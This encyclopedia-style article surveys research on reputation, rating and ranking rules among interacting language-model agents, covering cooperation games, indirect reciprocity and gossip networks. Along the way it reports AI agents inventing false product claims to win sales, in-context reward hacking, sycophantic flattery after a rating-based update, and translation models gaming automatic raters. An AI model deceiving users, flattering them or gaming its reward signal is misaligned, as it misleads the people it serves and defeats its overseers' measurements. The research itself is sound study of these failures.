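# Feedback and ranking mechanisms in populations of interacting AI agents

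## How a feedback rule works in a population of AI agents

A feedback rule is a procedure that records how the members of a group behave, turns the record into a score or ranking, and attaches consequences to the result. Online marketplaces have applied such rules to human sellers since the 1990s. Buyers rate sellers with stars, the site averages the ratings, and sellers with low averages lose business. An AI agent is a system that chooses actions toward a goal over several steps, usually using a large language model. Agents now work under similar rules. Registries on public blockchains list agents along with feedback from their clients, agents vote on one another's posts on the social network Moltbook, and shopping agents choose products for their users from ranked lists. A population is a set of agents whose results depend on one another's behaviour. Within a population, a feedback rule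 determines which behaviour is rewarded, so it tends to change the behaviour it measures.

### The loop

A feedback rule works as a loop. An agent acts, someone records a judgment of the act, and the platform combines the judgments. The platform then shows the result to others, or uses it to decide which agents get partners or customers and which survive. The agents adapt and act again.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a simulated marketplace that contains every one of these steps. They drew on the real catalogues of 3,350 brands and had a language model write the listings for each merchant, with thirty merchants to a market. A merchant sees some of the true attributes of its product and the current listings of its rivals. It can stop at the truth, or it can add an invented attribute such as "fully waterproof", which attracts buyers.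 The platform has no way to check the claim. It sees only complaints, and the complaint rate in round $t$ is

$$D_t = p_{\text{det}}\,H_t + p_{\text{false}}\,(1-H_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the harm from invented claims, $p_{\text{det}}$ the chance that a misled buyer complains, $p_{\text{false}}$ the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake, and $\varepsilon_t$ random noise. From the complaints the platform updates the merchant's reputation $r$, a number between 0 and 1 that the merchant sees as zero to five stars:

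$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \rho\,(1-r_t) - P$$

The rate $\rho$ sets how fast a damaged reputation recovers, and the platform designs the penalty $P$. Buyers favour merchants with more stars, so a fall in $r$ means fewer sales in the next round.

If the penalty is proportional to complaints, $P = cD_t$, it also lowers the reputation of honest merchants, because they still draw some mistaken complaints. An honest merchant's reputation settles below the maximum, at $r = 1 - c\,p_{\text{false}}/\rho$, where recovery balances the penalty. A harsher penalty lowers it further. In the simulation, honest merchants kept 91% of their sales under a strong flat penalty, and all of them when Yang and colleagues set the platform to ignore complaints up to the normal level of mistakes.

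The feedback loop can also fail when agents do not act on the record. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes markets in which language-model experts sold services to language-model consumers who could not judge what they needed. Repeated dealings barely restrained the dishonest experts, because the consumers did not act on what they had seen. Among experts with a preference for efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and under-treatment but increased unnecessary treatment.

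### Ratings, scores, reputations and rankings

Ratings, scores, reputations and rankings belong to different stages of the feedback loop, though everyday speech uses the words almost interchangeably. A rating is one rater's judgment of one agent or item, such as four stars from a client. A score combines many ratings or results into one number, such as a mean of 4.3. Reputation is what others believe or can look up about an agent's past conduct, and it may take the form of a score, a label or text. A ranking puts agents in order, usually by score.

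Some working systems keep the stages separate. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) presents a design in which each agent keeps three figures about every other agent: a first-hand rating of its behaviour, a rating of how far to trust its reports about third parties, and an overall reputation that combines direct experience with other agents' reports. Because the first two are separate, an agent can rate another's behaviour highly and still place little trust in its reports. All three figures start from a prior that treats every level of reliability as equally likely.

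The places in a ranking of $n$ agents always add up to $n(n+1)/2$, so the average place is $(n+1)/2$ however well or badly the agents behave, and one agent can move up only if another moves down. Scores, unlike places, can rise for every agent at once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which cooperation helps the group, and rescaled the payoffs so that 0 stood for universal refusal to cooperate and 1 for full cooperation. The average payoff was 0.07 when the models played without any supporting rule and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts, but their average rank was 3.5 in both cases.

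An agent rewarded by rank gains as much from a rival's fall as from its own improvement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the concern that selecting systems on relative performance could favour dispositions such as aggression, deception and spite. A score avoids this problem only if an agent's reward doesn't depend on how other agents score. If a platform admits every agent rated above 4.5 stars, all of them can get in. But if it divides a fixed number of customters among agents according to their stars, the score works like a ranking, because an agent can gain customers when a rival's rating falls.

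### Three ways of adapting

A language-model agent can respond to feedback without any change to the model. The surrounding software adds past actions and their results to the model's context, the text it reads before answering, and this changes its later answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this in-context reinforcement learning and describes answers that improve as the record of earlier responses and rewards grows. The improvement may not extend to safety. *LCO* (2026) defines in-context reward hacking as the case where, over a series of steps, an agent's helpfulness score rises above its starting level while its safety score falls below its own.

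Agents that read feedback do not always react to it. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, the penalty alone hardly changed the merchants' behaviour. A short note was effective when inserted only after rounds in which a merchant's score had fallen. It told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them, without mentioning honesty. When a memory of the lesson was added, the fabricated share of added claims fell by 0.57 and 0.62 for the two models that had fabricated most, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two. A generic note given at the same points had no effect. Explaining in every round how fabrication affects reputation, and how reputation affects sales, was not enough either. The merchants' stated reasoning often mentioned correcting themselves, but about half of their added claims were still false.

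Training changes the model's internal parameters, so the adaptation persists when the context is gone. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models write pairs of sales pitches, let twenty simulated customers choose between them, and trained each model on the pitches that the majority preferred. In a version that also trained the models to predict the customers' comments, Llama-3.1-8B beat its untrained self in about 56% of contests, and human participants preferred its pitches at a similar rate. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14%, although it was instructed to be truthful. The absolute change is small, and on a social-media task the same model produced less disinformation after training. Across most combinations of model and task, though, success with the audience and harmful content rose together.

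Selection can change how a population behaves without any individual agent learning, because users and developers keep or copy the agents with the best results and drop the rest. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model in which a type's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Selection strengthened whatever behavior the rule already rewarded. Without a rule supporting cooperation, the more cooperative models died out and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. When the same partners met repeatedly and remembered each other, selection raised the average from 0.59 to 0.99.

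### Goodhart's law

All three routes push agents toward whatever the rule measures, which is rarely what anyone cares about. The economist Charles Goodhart described the resulting problem in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the relationship between inflation and the chosen measure mostly broke down once the measure became a target. The usual wording of Goodhart's law, from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

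*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are fairly common (a "long tail"), a search for the highest score mostly turns up cases where the measure is badly wrong.

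OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a widely used model, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and users in a trial had liked it, though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It blamed a combination of changes, including the ratings, so the episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

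An invented example shows what a ranking adds. Four translation agents share 100 jobs a week. Clients leave star ratings, and the platform ranks the agents by mean rating and gives them 40, 30, 20 and 10 jobs, from highest to lowest. The clients cannot read the source language, so they judge a translation by how smoothly it reads. At the start, agents A, B, C and D translate 95%, 94%, 93% and 92% of their jobs faithfully. Then D learns to skip awkward passages, smooth over the gaps and attach a friendly note. Its mean rating rises by 0.4 stars, and its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points. The other three lose jobs and copy the method, and their ratings and accuracy change by the same amounts.

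| | At the start | After D changes | After all change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 stars, 40 jobs | 4.4 stars, 30 jobs | 4.8 stars, 40 jobs |
| B | 4.3 stars, 30 jobs | 4.3 stars, 20 jobs | 4.7 stars, 30 jobs |
| C | 4.2 stars, 20 jobs | 4.2 stars, 10 jobs | 4.6 stars, 20 jobs |
| D | 4.1 stars, 10 jobs | 4.5 stars, 40 jobs | 4.5 stars, 10 jobs |
| Mean stars | 4.25 | 4.35 | 4.65 |
| Faithful translations | 94 | 85 | 74 |

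The final ranking is the same as the initial one, and D has lost its advantage. The average star rating has risen, and a quarter of the translations are now unfaithful.

Real translation systems go wrong in a similar way when the rater is a program. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic raters that compare a translation with its source text alone. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best, one such rater gave −2.36 to a Korean sentence when the task called for Chinese. Training on these scores amplified the rater's errors, until in some language pairs the model just repeated the source sentence, which earned a perfect score. Liu and colleagues fixed the reward by adding checks on word coverage and on the language of the output. Organisers of translation contests face the same problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi,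 Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among their own drafts, and left the official ranking to human judges. Using a different metric for the final evaluation may not help much. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that scores lose their link with human judgment even when the tuning and evaluation metrics are only related, not identical.

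### Why no agent turns back

In the last column of the table, A would fall from first place to last if it alone returned to careful work. B or C would also fall to last by switching alone, and D, which is already last, would gain nothing. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

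The translators get as many jobs as before, and their clients bear the loss. In a social dilemma, the agents themselves suffer, because each gains by not cooperating even though all would be better off if all cooperated. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table below shows the payoffs in the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, with the row agent's payoff first in each cell.

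| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (2,2) | (0,3) |
| Defect | (3,0) | (1,1) |

An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 2. An agent gets 3 points instead of 2 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. Because defecting always gives an agent more points, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where each agent gets 1 point, although both prefer mutual cooperation, where each gets 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model almost always defected when told to maximise their own points in a single round. The only exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time.

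The table also shows that defecting earns an agent exactly 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. A feedback rule therefore makes cooperation the selfish choice if it makes defectors expect to lose more than 1 point later, through worse partners or fewer of them.

### What is different about AI populations

Much of the theory behind feedback rules assumes human participants, who are few, slow and tied to one identity. An operator can easily copy a software agent, or abandon it and start again under a new name. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a good reputation restrains an agent's controller only if keeping it is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating, after allowing for the cost of building a new identity. The restraint weakens as that cost falls, and a controller can also automate a set of identities to rate one another.

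Many agents also run on a few similar models, so they share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A model acting as judge therefore accepts wrong answers that match its own. The paper also found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own provider.

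Correlated errors weaken a feedback rule that averages many ratings, because averaging helps mainly when independent errors cancel. Averaging 100 independent raters cuts the typical error by 90%, but only by about 13% if their errors correlate at 0.75. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasting is a different task from rating, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence of correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems is still limited.

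*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, which often rules out human oversight in real time. People take that safeguard for granted in human markets. The paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse widely attributed to automated trading programs reacting to one another. A faulty feedback rule could likewise run for many rounds before anyone looks at the scores.

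Finally, these agents take much of their direction from written instructions, whose effects are hard to predict. Yang and colleagues tested six wordings of a demand for honesty on merchants under pressure to win sales at all costs. With the demand, 43% to 93% of the claims the merchants added were false, compared with 82% to 99% without it. Only a warning that described the reputation penalty made a large difference, and only for some models. With that warning, the share of false claims was 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

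## Reputation as a basis for cooperation between strangers

Two agents that meet repeatedly can repay each other's help and punish each other's refusals. In a large population, most partners are strangers who may never meet again, so a cheated agent may have no chance to respond. Cooperation can still work through indirect reciprocity, in which an agent that helps one partner later earns help from others who learn what it did. Biologists developed this theory to explain why people help strangers, and researchers now use it to study language models.

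### The donation game

The standard model is the donation game. A giver can give up $c$ points so that a receiver gains a larger number of points, $b$. If the giver refuses, neither agent gains or loses anything. When two agents each decide whether to help the other, with $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, the game is the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, except that each payoff is 1 point lower.

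In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave every agent a public image score that rose by 1 when the agent helped and fell by 1 when it refused. Each agent helped only receivers whose score reached its own threshold. In one simulation, 100 agents started with random thresholds, and agents that earned more points left more offspring. Each act of help gave the receiver ten times as many points as the helper lost. After 166 generations, every agent had a threshold of 0, so agents helped newcomers and refused anyone that had refused more often than it had helped. This result depended on judging the receiver, because when agents considered only their own scores, they helped in fewer than 0.1% of encounters.

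Cooperation also requires agents to know enough about one another. Suppose every agent helps unless it knows that the receiver is a defector, and that it knows a given partner's reputation with probability $q$. Over one turn as giver and one as receiver, a cooperator pays $c$ and receives $b$. A lone defector pays nothing, but it receives $b$ only from partners who do not know its reputation, so it earns $(1-q)b$ on average. These are the payoffs that *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* uses for indirect reciprocity. Defection does not pay if

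$$b - c > (1-q)\,b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{c}{b}$$

Suppose that helping gives the recipient $b = 2$ points and takes $c = 1$ point from the helper, and that agents know a fraction $q$ of their partners' reputations. Cooperators then earn more than defectors only if $q$ is greater than one half. A cooperator earns 1 point, while a defector earns 0.4 points if $q = 0.8$ and 1.4 points if $q = 0.3$.

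Nowak and Sigmund reached the same threshold through a more detailed model, which adds two requirements. First, agents must stay in the game long enough for a bad reputation to lower their payoff. The expected number of rounds must exceed $(bq+c)/(bq-c)$, where an agent is either giver or receiver in each round. With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, this threshold is 3 rounds if every reputation is known and 11 if $q = 0.6$. Second, enough agents must already be using reputations. If every reputation is known and agents expect ten rounds, about 61% of the population must refuse known defectors before doing so earns more than defecting. A reputation system is therefore hard to establish among defectors, even when it would be stable once established.

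If agents rely on what they happen to see, the threshold also becomes harder to reach as a population grows. In simulations where about ten onlookers observed each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. A public registry can prevent this decline if agents consult it.

Agents must also act on the reputations they find. The formula assumes that they always help partners with good reputations and always refuse known defectors. More generally, if partners help a cooperator with probability $h_C$ and a defector with probability $h_D$, cooperators do better than defectors only if $b\,h_C - c > b\,h_D$, or $h_C - h_D > c/b$. With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, the probability of receiving help must be more than 50 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors. If agents know 90% of reputations but ignore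 half of the bad ones, the difference is only 45 points, and defectors do better.

### Four assessment rules

So far, a bad reputation has meant only that an agent refused to help. But an agent may have a good reason to refuse, and an assessment rule determines whether observers take that reason into account. The table gives four rules in the form used in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). Each entry is the reputation the giver receives.

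| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

The rules are the same for conduct toward good agents and differ only in the last two columns. Suppose agent B has refused to help a good agent, so it has a bad reputation under all four rules. Agent A, which has a good reputation, then refuses to help B.

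Under image scoring, A's refusal to help B makes A bad as well. If agent C then refuses A for that reason, C becomes bad too, and the punishment of one defector spreads to agents that were only enforcing the rule. A could have protected its reputation by giving up 1 point to help B, but then B would have escaped punishment. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that punishing others lowers an agent's own score.

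Under simple standing, A's refusal hurts only B. A would also have kept its good reputation by helping B, so the rule permits punishment without requiring it. Under shunning, A gets a bad reputation whatever it does, just because it met B. Under stern judging, A keeps its good reputation only because it refused. If it had helped B, it would have lost both a point and its good reputation. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) presented this rule as a simple norm that promotes cooperation.

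Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, searched systematically for rules that keep a population cooperative. Observers in their model can judge a giver by its action, its earlier reputation and the receiver's reputation. Combining the possible judging rules with the possible rules for when to help gives 4,096 strategies. Eight of them, now known as the "leading eight", sustain cooperation and resist invasion by defectors. All eight let a good agent refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two that ignore the giver's earlier reputation. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight.

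### Errors and disagreement

The search assumed that everyone agrees on each individual's reputation. In practice, observers miss events, misread them or weigh them differently, and some rules amplify the small disagreements that result.

Suppose two observers disagree about whether B is good, and both watch A choose whether to help B. Under image scoring they judge A the same way, because B's reputation does not matter. Under simple standing they agree about A only if A helps, and under shunning only if A refuses. Under stern judging they disagree about A whatever it does, since the act that is right toward a good agent is wrong toward a bad one. Their disagreement about B then leads them to disagree about A, and later about whoever deals with A next.

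Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated the leading eight strategies with private opinions. Each agent saw 90% of the encounters between others and misread what it saw 5% of the time. Under stern judging, the reputations agents assigned eventually became random. They then let agents copy more successful strategies, with the benefit of receiving help set at five times the cost of giving it. Each of the eight strategies competed separately against unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. Defectors took over almost completely in the simulations with simple standing and with stern judging.

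Besides disagreement, another reason was that both rules give a good reputation to a bad agent that refuses to cooperate with another bad agent, so defectors can restore their reputations by refusing to cooperate with one another. In mixed populations, agents using simple standing considered 31% of defectors good, and agents using stern judging considered 50% good.

The best of the eight was consistent standing, which resembles stern judging except that two bad agents are supposed to help each other. It made up 89% of the population on average, but the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

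More detailed reputations can help populations recover from disagreements. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* describes later work in which agents kept graded scores instead of labelling one another good or bad. Under four of the rules, populations recovered more often and more quickly. A scale between the simple good/bad label and a very fine score worked best. Agents can also reduce disagreement by comparing opinions, as people do when they gossip. A shared database may not remove all disagreement, because agents may interpret the same record differently.

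### How language models assign reputations

Pires and colleagues tested which assessment rules language models apply. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions in which one person either helped another or refused. Each description stated whether the receiver had a good or bad reputation, and the model judged the giver "good" or "bad". The descriptions varied in wording, in what the receiver needed, and in the gender and regional origin of the names. A model's rule is defined by how often it answered "good" for each of the four combinations of action and receiver reputation, so it can fall between the rules in the table.

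Almost all the models rated helping a good receiver as good and refusing one as bad. The exception was Llama 2 7B, an older, small model. Most also rated helping a bad receiver as good but differed on whether refusing one was acceptable, so their rules fell between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no clear rule toward bad receivers. In most model families, larger and newer versions were closer to simple standing, which takes more of the context into account.

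The models' answers also depended on details that none of the rules mention. Nearly all the models judged somewhat differently depending on the gender and apparent cultural background of the people involved, and the kind of help requested had a larger effect. Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied much more than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was fairly consistent.

Pires and colleagues estimated the effect on cooperation by simulating populations of 100 individuals in which everyone adopted one model's verdicts. Individuals could always help, never help, or help only those with good reputations, and they tended to imitate whoever was doing better. Recipients gained five times what givers lost, and mistakes occurred 1% of the time. With public reputations, givers were predicted to help in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning.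 For most of the language models, the figure was between 50% and 75%.

Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation when reputations were public and almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose rule was close to image scoring, produced a moderate amount in both cases. This matches the earlier theory, since image scoring prevents disagreements from spreading. GPT-4o's rule looked similar to simple standing, but it produced little cooperation even with public reputations because it sometimes approved of refusing to help a good receiver. Such leniency narrows the difference in treatment between cooperators and defectors.

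Pires and colleagues told four models that their verdicts could influence others and that their goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved toward image scoring, which makes cooperation more robust when reputations are private. When reputations are public, however, the simulation predicts less cooperation under image scoring than under simple standing, so the instructions could reduce cooperation if a model already uses simple standing.

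These predictions assume that all members of a population consult the same model and accept its verdict. If agents consulted different models, the models would apply different rules, and agents could disagree about someone's reputation even with public records. The simulated individuals also followed fixed rules for responding to reputations, so the study shows how models judge others but not how they act when their own points are at stake.

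### Reputation against other ways to sustain cooperation

In the *CoopEval* experiments, Tewolde and colleagues tested the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). They gave the possible actions neutral names so that the models would be less likely to recognise the games.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, there were three games:

- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute 1 point to a pool. The pool grows by half and is divided equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point of its own contribution.
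- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns that same lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both charge 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner who will multiply it, and the partner decides whether to share the returns.

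The models played each game once with no supporting rule, and then under four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players met again and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed at random every round, and each player saw its new partner's last three rounds. A second version of reputation also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners, so that a player could work out whether a past refusal to cooperate was justified. With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

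The other two mechanisms do not rely on memory. A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players can see. A contract sets payments between players based on their actions, and takes effect only if everyone signs. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

The table gives average payoffs on the scale introduced earlier, where 1 stands for full cooperation.

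| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
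| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Reputation helped a good deal in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, but not at all in the traveller's dilemma. It did worse than repetition in every game.

Some evidence suggests that the records mattered. GPT-4o cooperated most when no rule supported cooperation, and it earned the least in that condition. With the simpler form of reputation, it ranked third of the six models, ahead of GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini. Partners may have rewarded its cooperative record, although the ranking combines four quite different games.

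The extended record should have helped, because it distinguishes a selfish refusal from a justified one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they presented it, did more harm than good. They gave the models records nested inside other records and didn't explain what should count as good conduct. The evidence of harm is mixed. The extended record clearly did worse in the trust game and the public goods game, but it did better in two of the five prisoner's dilemma settings that varied the length of the record and the chance of another round.

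### Why contracts and mediators did better

With contracts and mediators, an agent doesn't have to predict how strangers will treat it later. For example, a contract for the prisoner's dilemma might require anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. An agent then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other player does, so cooperating is in its own interest within a single round.

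A mediator can do nearly as much. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player also delegates.

The vote also made up for bad proposals, since the group needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing the best choice whatever the others did. Mediators scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

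Mediation and contracts both require institutions that may not exist. A mediator must follow its published plan, and someone must enforce the payments in a contract. Outcomes can also be unequal even when the average is good. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied widely between runs.

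When Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection among the models, average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 under mediators, contracts and repetition. The simulations did not include reputation because they require a payoff for each combination of models, which is not available when partners change every round. The finding that competition strengthens cooperation therefore does not extend to reputation.

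### The theorem and the models' behaviour

The weak results for reputation are surprising because Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish agents. The theorem covers any game in which some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium. Under each mechanism, the players can reach that better outcome with strategies that no player gains by abandoning at any point. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round.

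The proof for reputation uses a strict form of standing. Every agent starts out good and becomes permanently bad if it fails to cooperate when all its partners are good. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. To tell who is good, they need the extended record, going back to the first round. For agents that see only the partner's own record, or only the last few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which agents may not want to carry out the threat to punish.

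The three-round record still made cooperation worthwhile in principle. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator. If partners respond by defecting for the three rounds in which they can see that defection, the agent loses 1 point in each. Because the game may end first, the expected loss is $0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 = 1.95$ points. The same calculation for the other games shows that the size of this incentive does not explain where reputation worked.

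| Game | Gain from one defection | Expected loss if partners respond | Score with partner's record only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.95 | 0.41 |
| Public goods | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 1 | 5.86 | 0.04 |
| Trust game | 10 | 11.71 | 0.67 |

Reputation failed completely in the traveller's dilemma, although the threatened loss was nearly six times the gain, and worked best in the trust game, where the loss was only slightly larger than the gain. A higher chance of another round should make a good reputation more valuable, but in the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, the models cooperated most when that chance was lowest.

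The calculation assumes that partners respond, but the models could not be sure they would. The theorem shows only that cooperation is one possible equilibrium. Universal defection is another, because an agent gains nothing from a good reputation if nobody rewards it. The models had no way to agree on which equilibrium to play. Apart from the two versions of Gemini, they defected in 50% to 100% of first-round choices, refusing to contribute in the public goods game or undercutting their partners in the traveller's dilemma. Later partners then saw records full of defections.

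The models also failed to reward good conduct reliably. They punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. An agent has little reason to maintain a good record if others treat it worse than a newcomer. In the terms of the donation game, $h_D$ was low, as the theory requires, but $h_C$ was not high enough.

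The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of their justifications under reputation, far more than under the other mechanisms. Reciprocity, or responding in kind to good or bad conduct, appeared occasionally under repetition but not under reputation. The models could evidently take future consequences into account, since they reached 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma when they kept the same partner. An agent with a single partner can see how that partner responds to its conduct, but an agent whose partners change depends on strangers to interpret its record correctly, and a few defectors can spoil the records of many others.

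*CoopEval* gave the models raw histories and left each of them to invent its own rule for assessing others, so private disagreements could spread. A different design might therefore work considerably better. Tewolde and colleagues left for future work a version in which the reputation system itself applies a stated rule and tells every agent who is in good standing.

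## Gossip and the choice of partners

In the *CoopEval* experiments, a central program kept each player's history and showed it to new partners. Without a central record, agents can form their own opinions of the agents they deal with and share those opinions with others. Researchers call any message about an absent third party gossip, whether it is favourable or not. An agent that hears enough gossip can avoid a defector it has never met.

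The value of an opinion depends partly on whether agents can choose their partners. Agents in the donation game cannot, so they can punish a defector only by refusing to help. An agent that can choose its partners can leave the defector instead. If enough others leave too, the defector is ostracized, meaning that nobody with a good reputation will deal with it.

Suppose agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. An agent therefore gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. If cooperators then avoid it, it can play only with other defectors and gets 1 point a round instead of 3. The first such round cancels the gain, and the defector loses another 2 points in each later round.

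### RepuNet

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, used these payoffs to test RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents form reputations and choose partners. The agents make every judgment themselves in response to prompts, without a fixed formula. They start with no links, and an agent adds a link to another when it is willing to deal with it again. Each encounter sets off the following steps:

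1. Each agent writes or revises its opinion of the other, using its previous opinion and what just happened. The opinion combines a short description with a score from −1 to 1.
2. Each agent revises its self-reputation, meaning its idea of how others see it. This is supposed to encourage it to protect its good name.
3. Each agent decides whether to create, keep or cut its link to the other.
4. Each agent decides whether to gossip about the encounter, and to whom.
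5. The listener rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip it found unreliable. It then revises its opinion of the target and may cut an existing link. It cannot create a link to an agent it has never met.

Ren and colleagues ran three scenarios five times each, with twenty agents based on GPT-4o mini. The first was the prisoner's dilemma above. In the second, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for the community. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee could then keep or break the agreement.

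The table shows the rate of cooperation over the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation accounted for most of the difference in cooperation. Adding gossip raised cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, which is within the reported margins of error. With just twenty agents, each could learn about many of the others directly. Gossip should matter more in a larger population, but these experiments did not test that.

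The content of the gossip may also explain its small effect. In the energy scenario, about 90% of it was positive, whereas people are usually thought to prefer negative gossip. Agents can learn little from praise about whom to avoid, and RepuNet's rules did not let praise create new links.

With RepuNet, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and left agents with low reputations isolated. Without it, agents in the energy scenario formed links indiscriminately, and the loose clusters in the investment scenario broke up. These network patterns come from one run of each scenario. Across all five runs, agents that cooperated more had better reputations, but this is partly because agents based reputations on cooperation.

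### ALIGN

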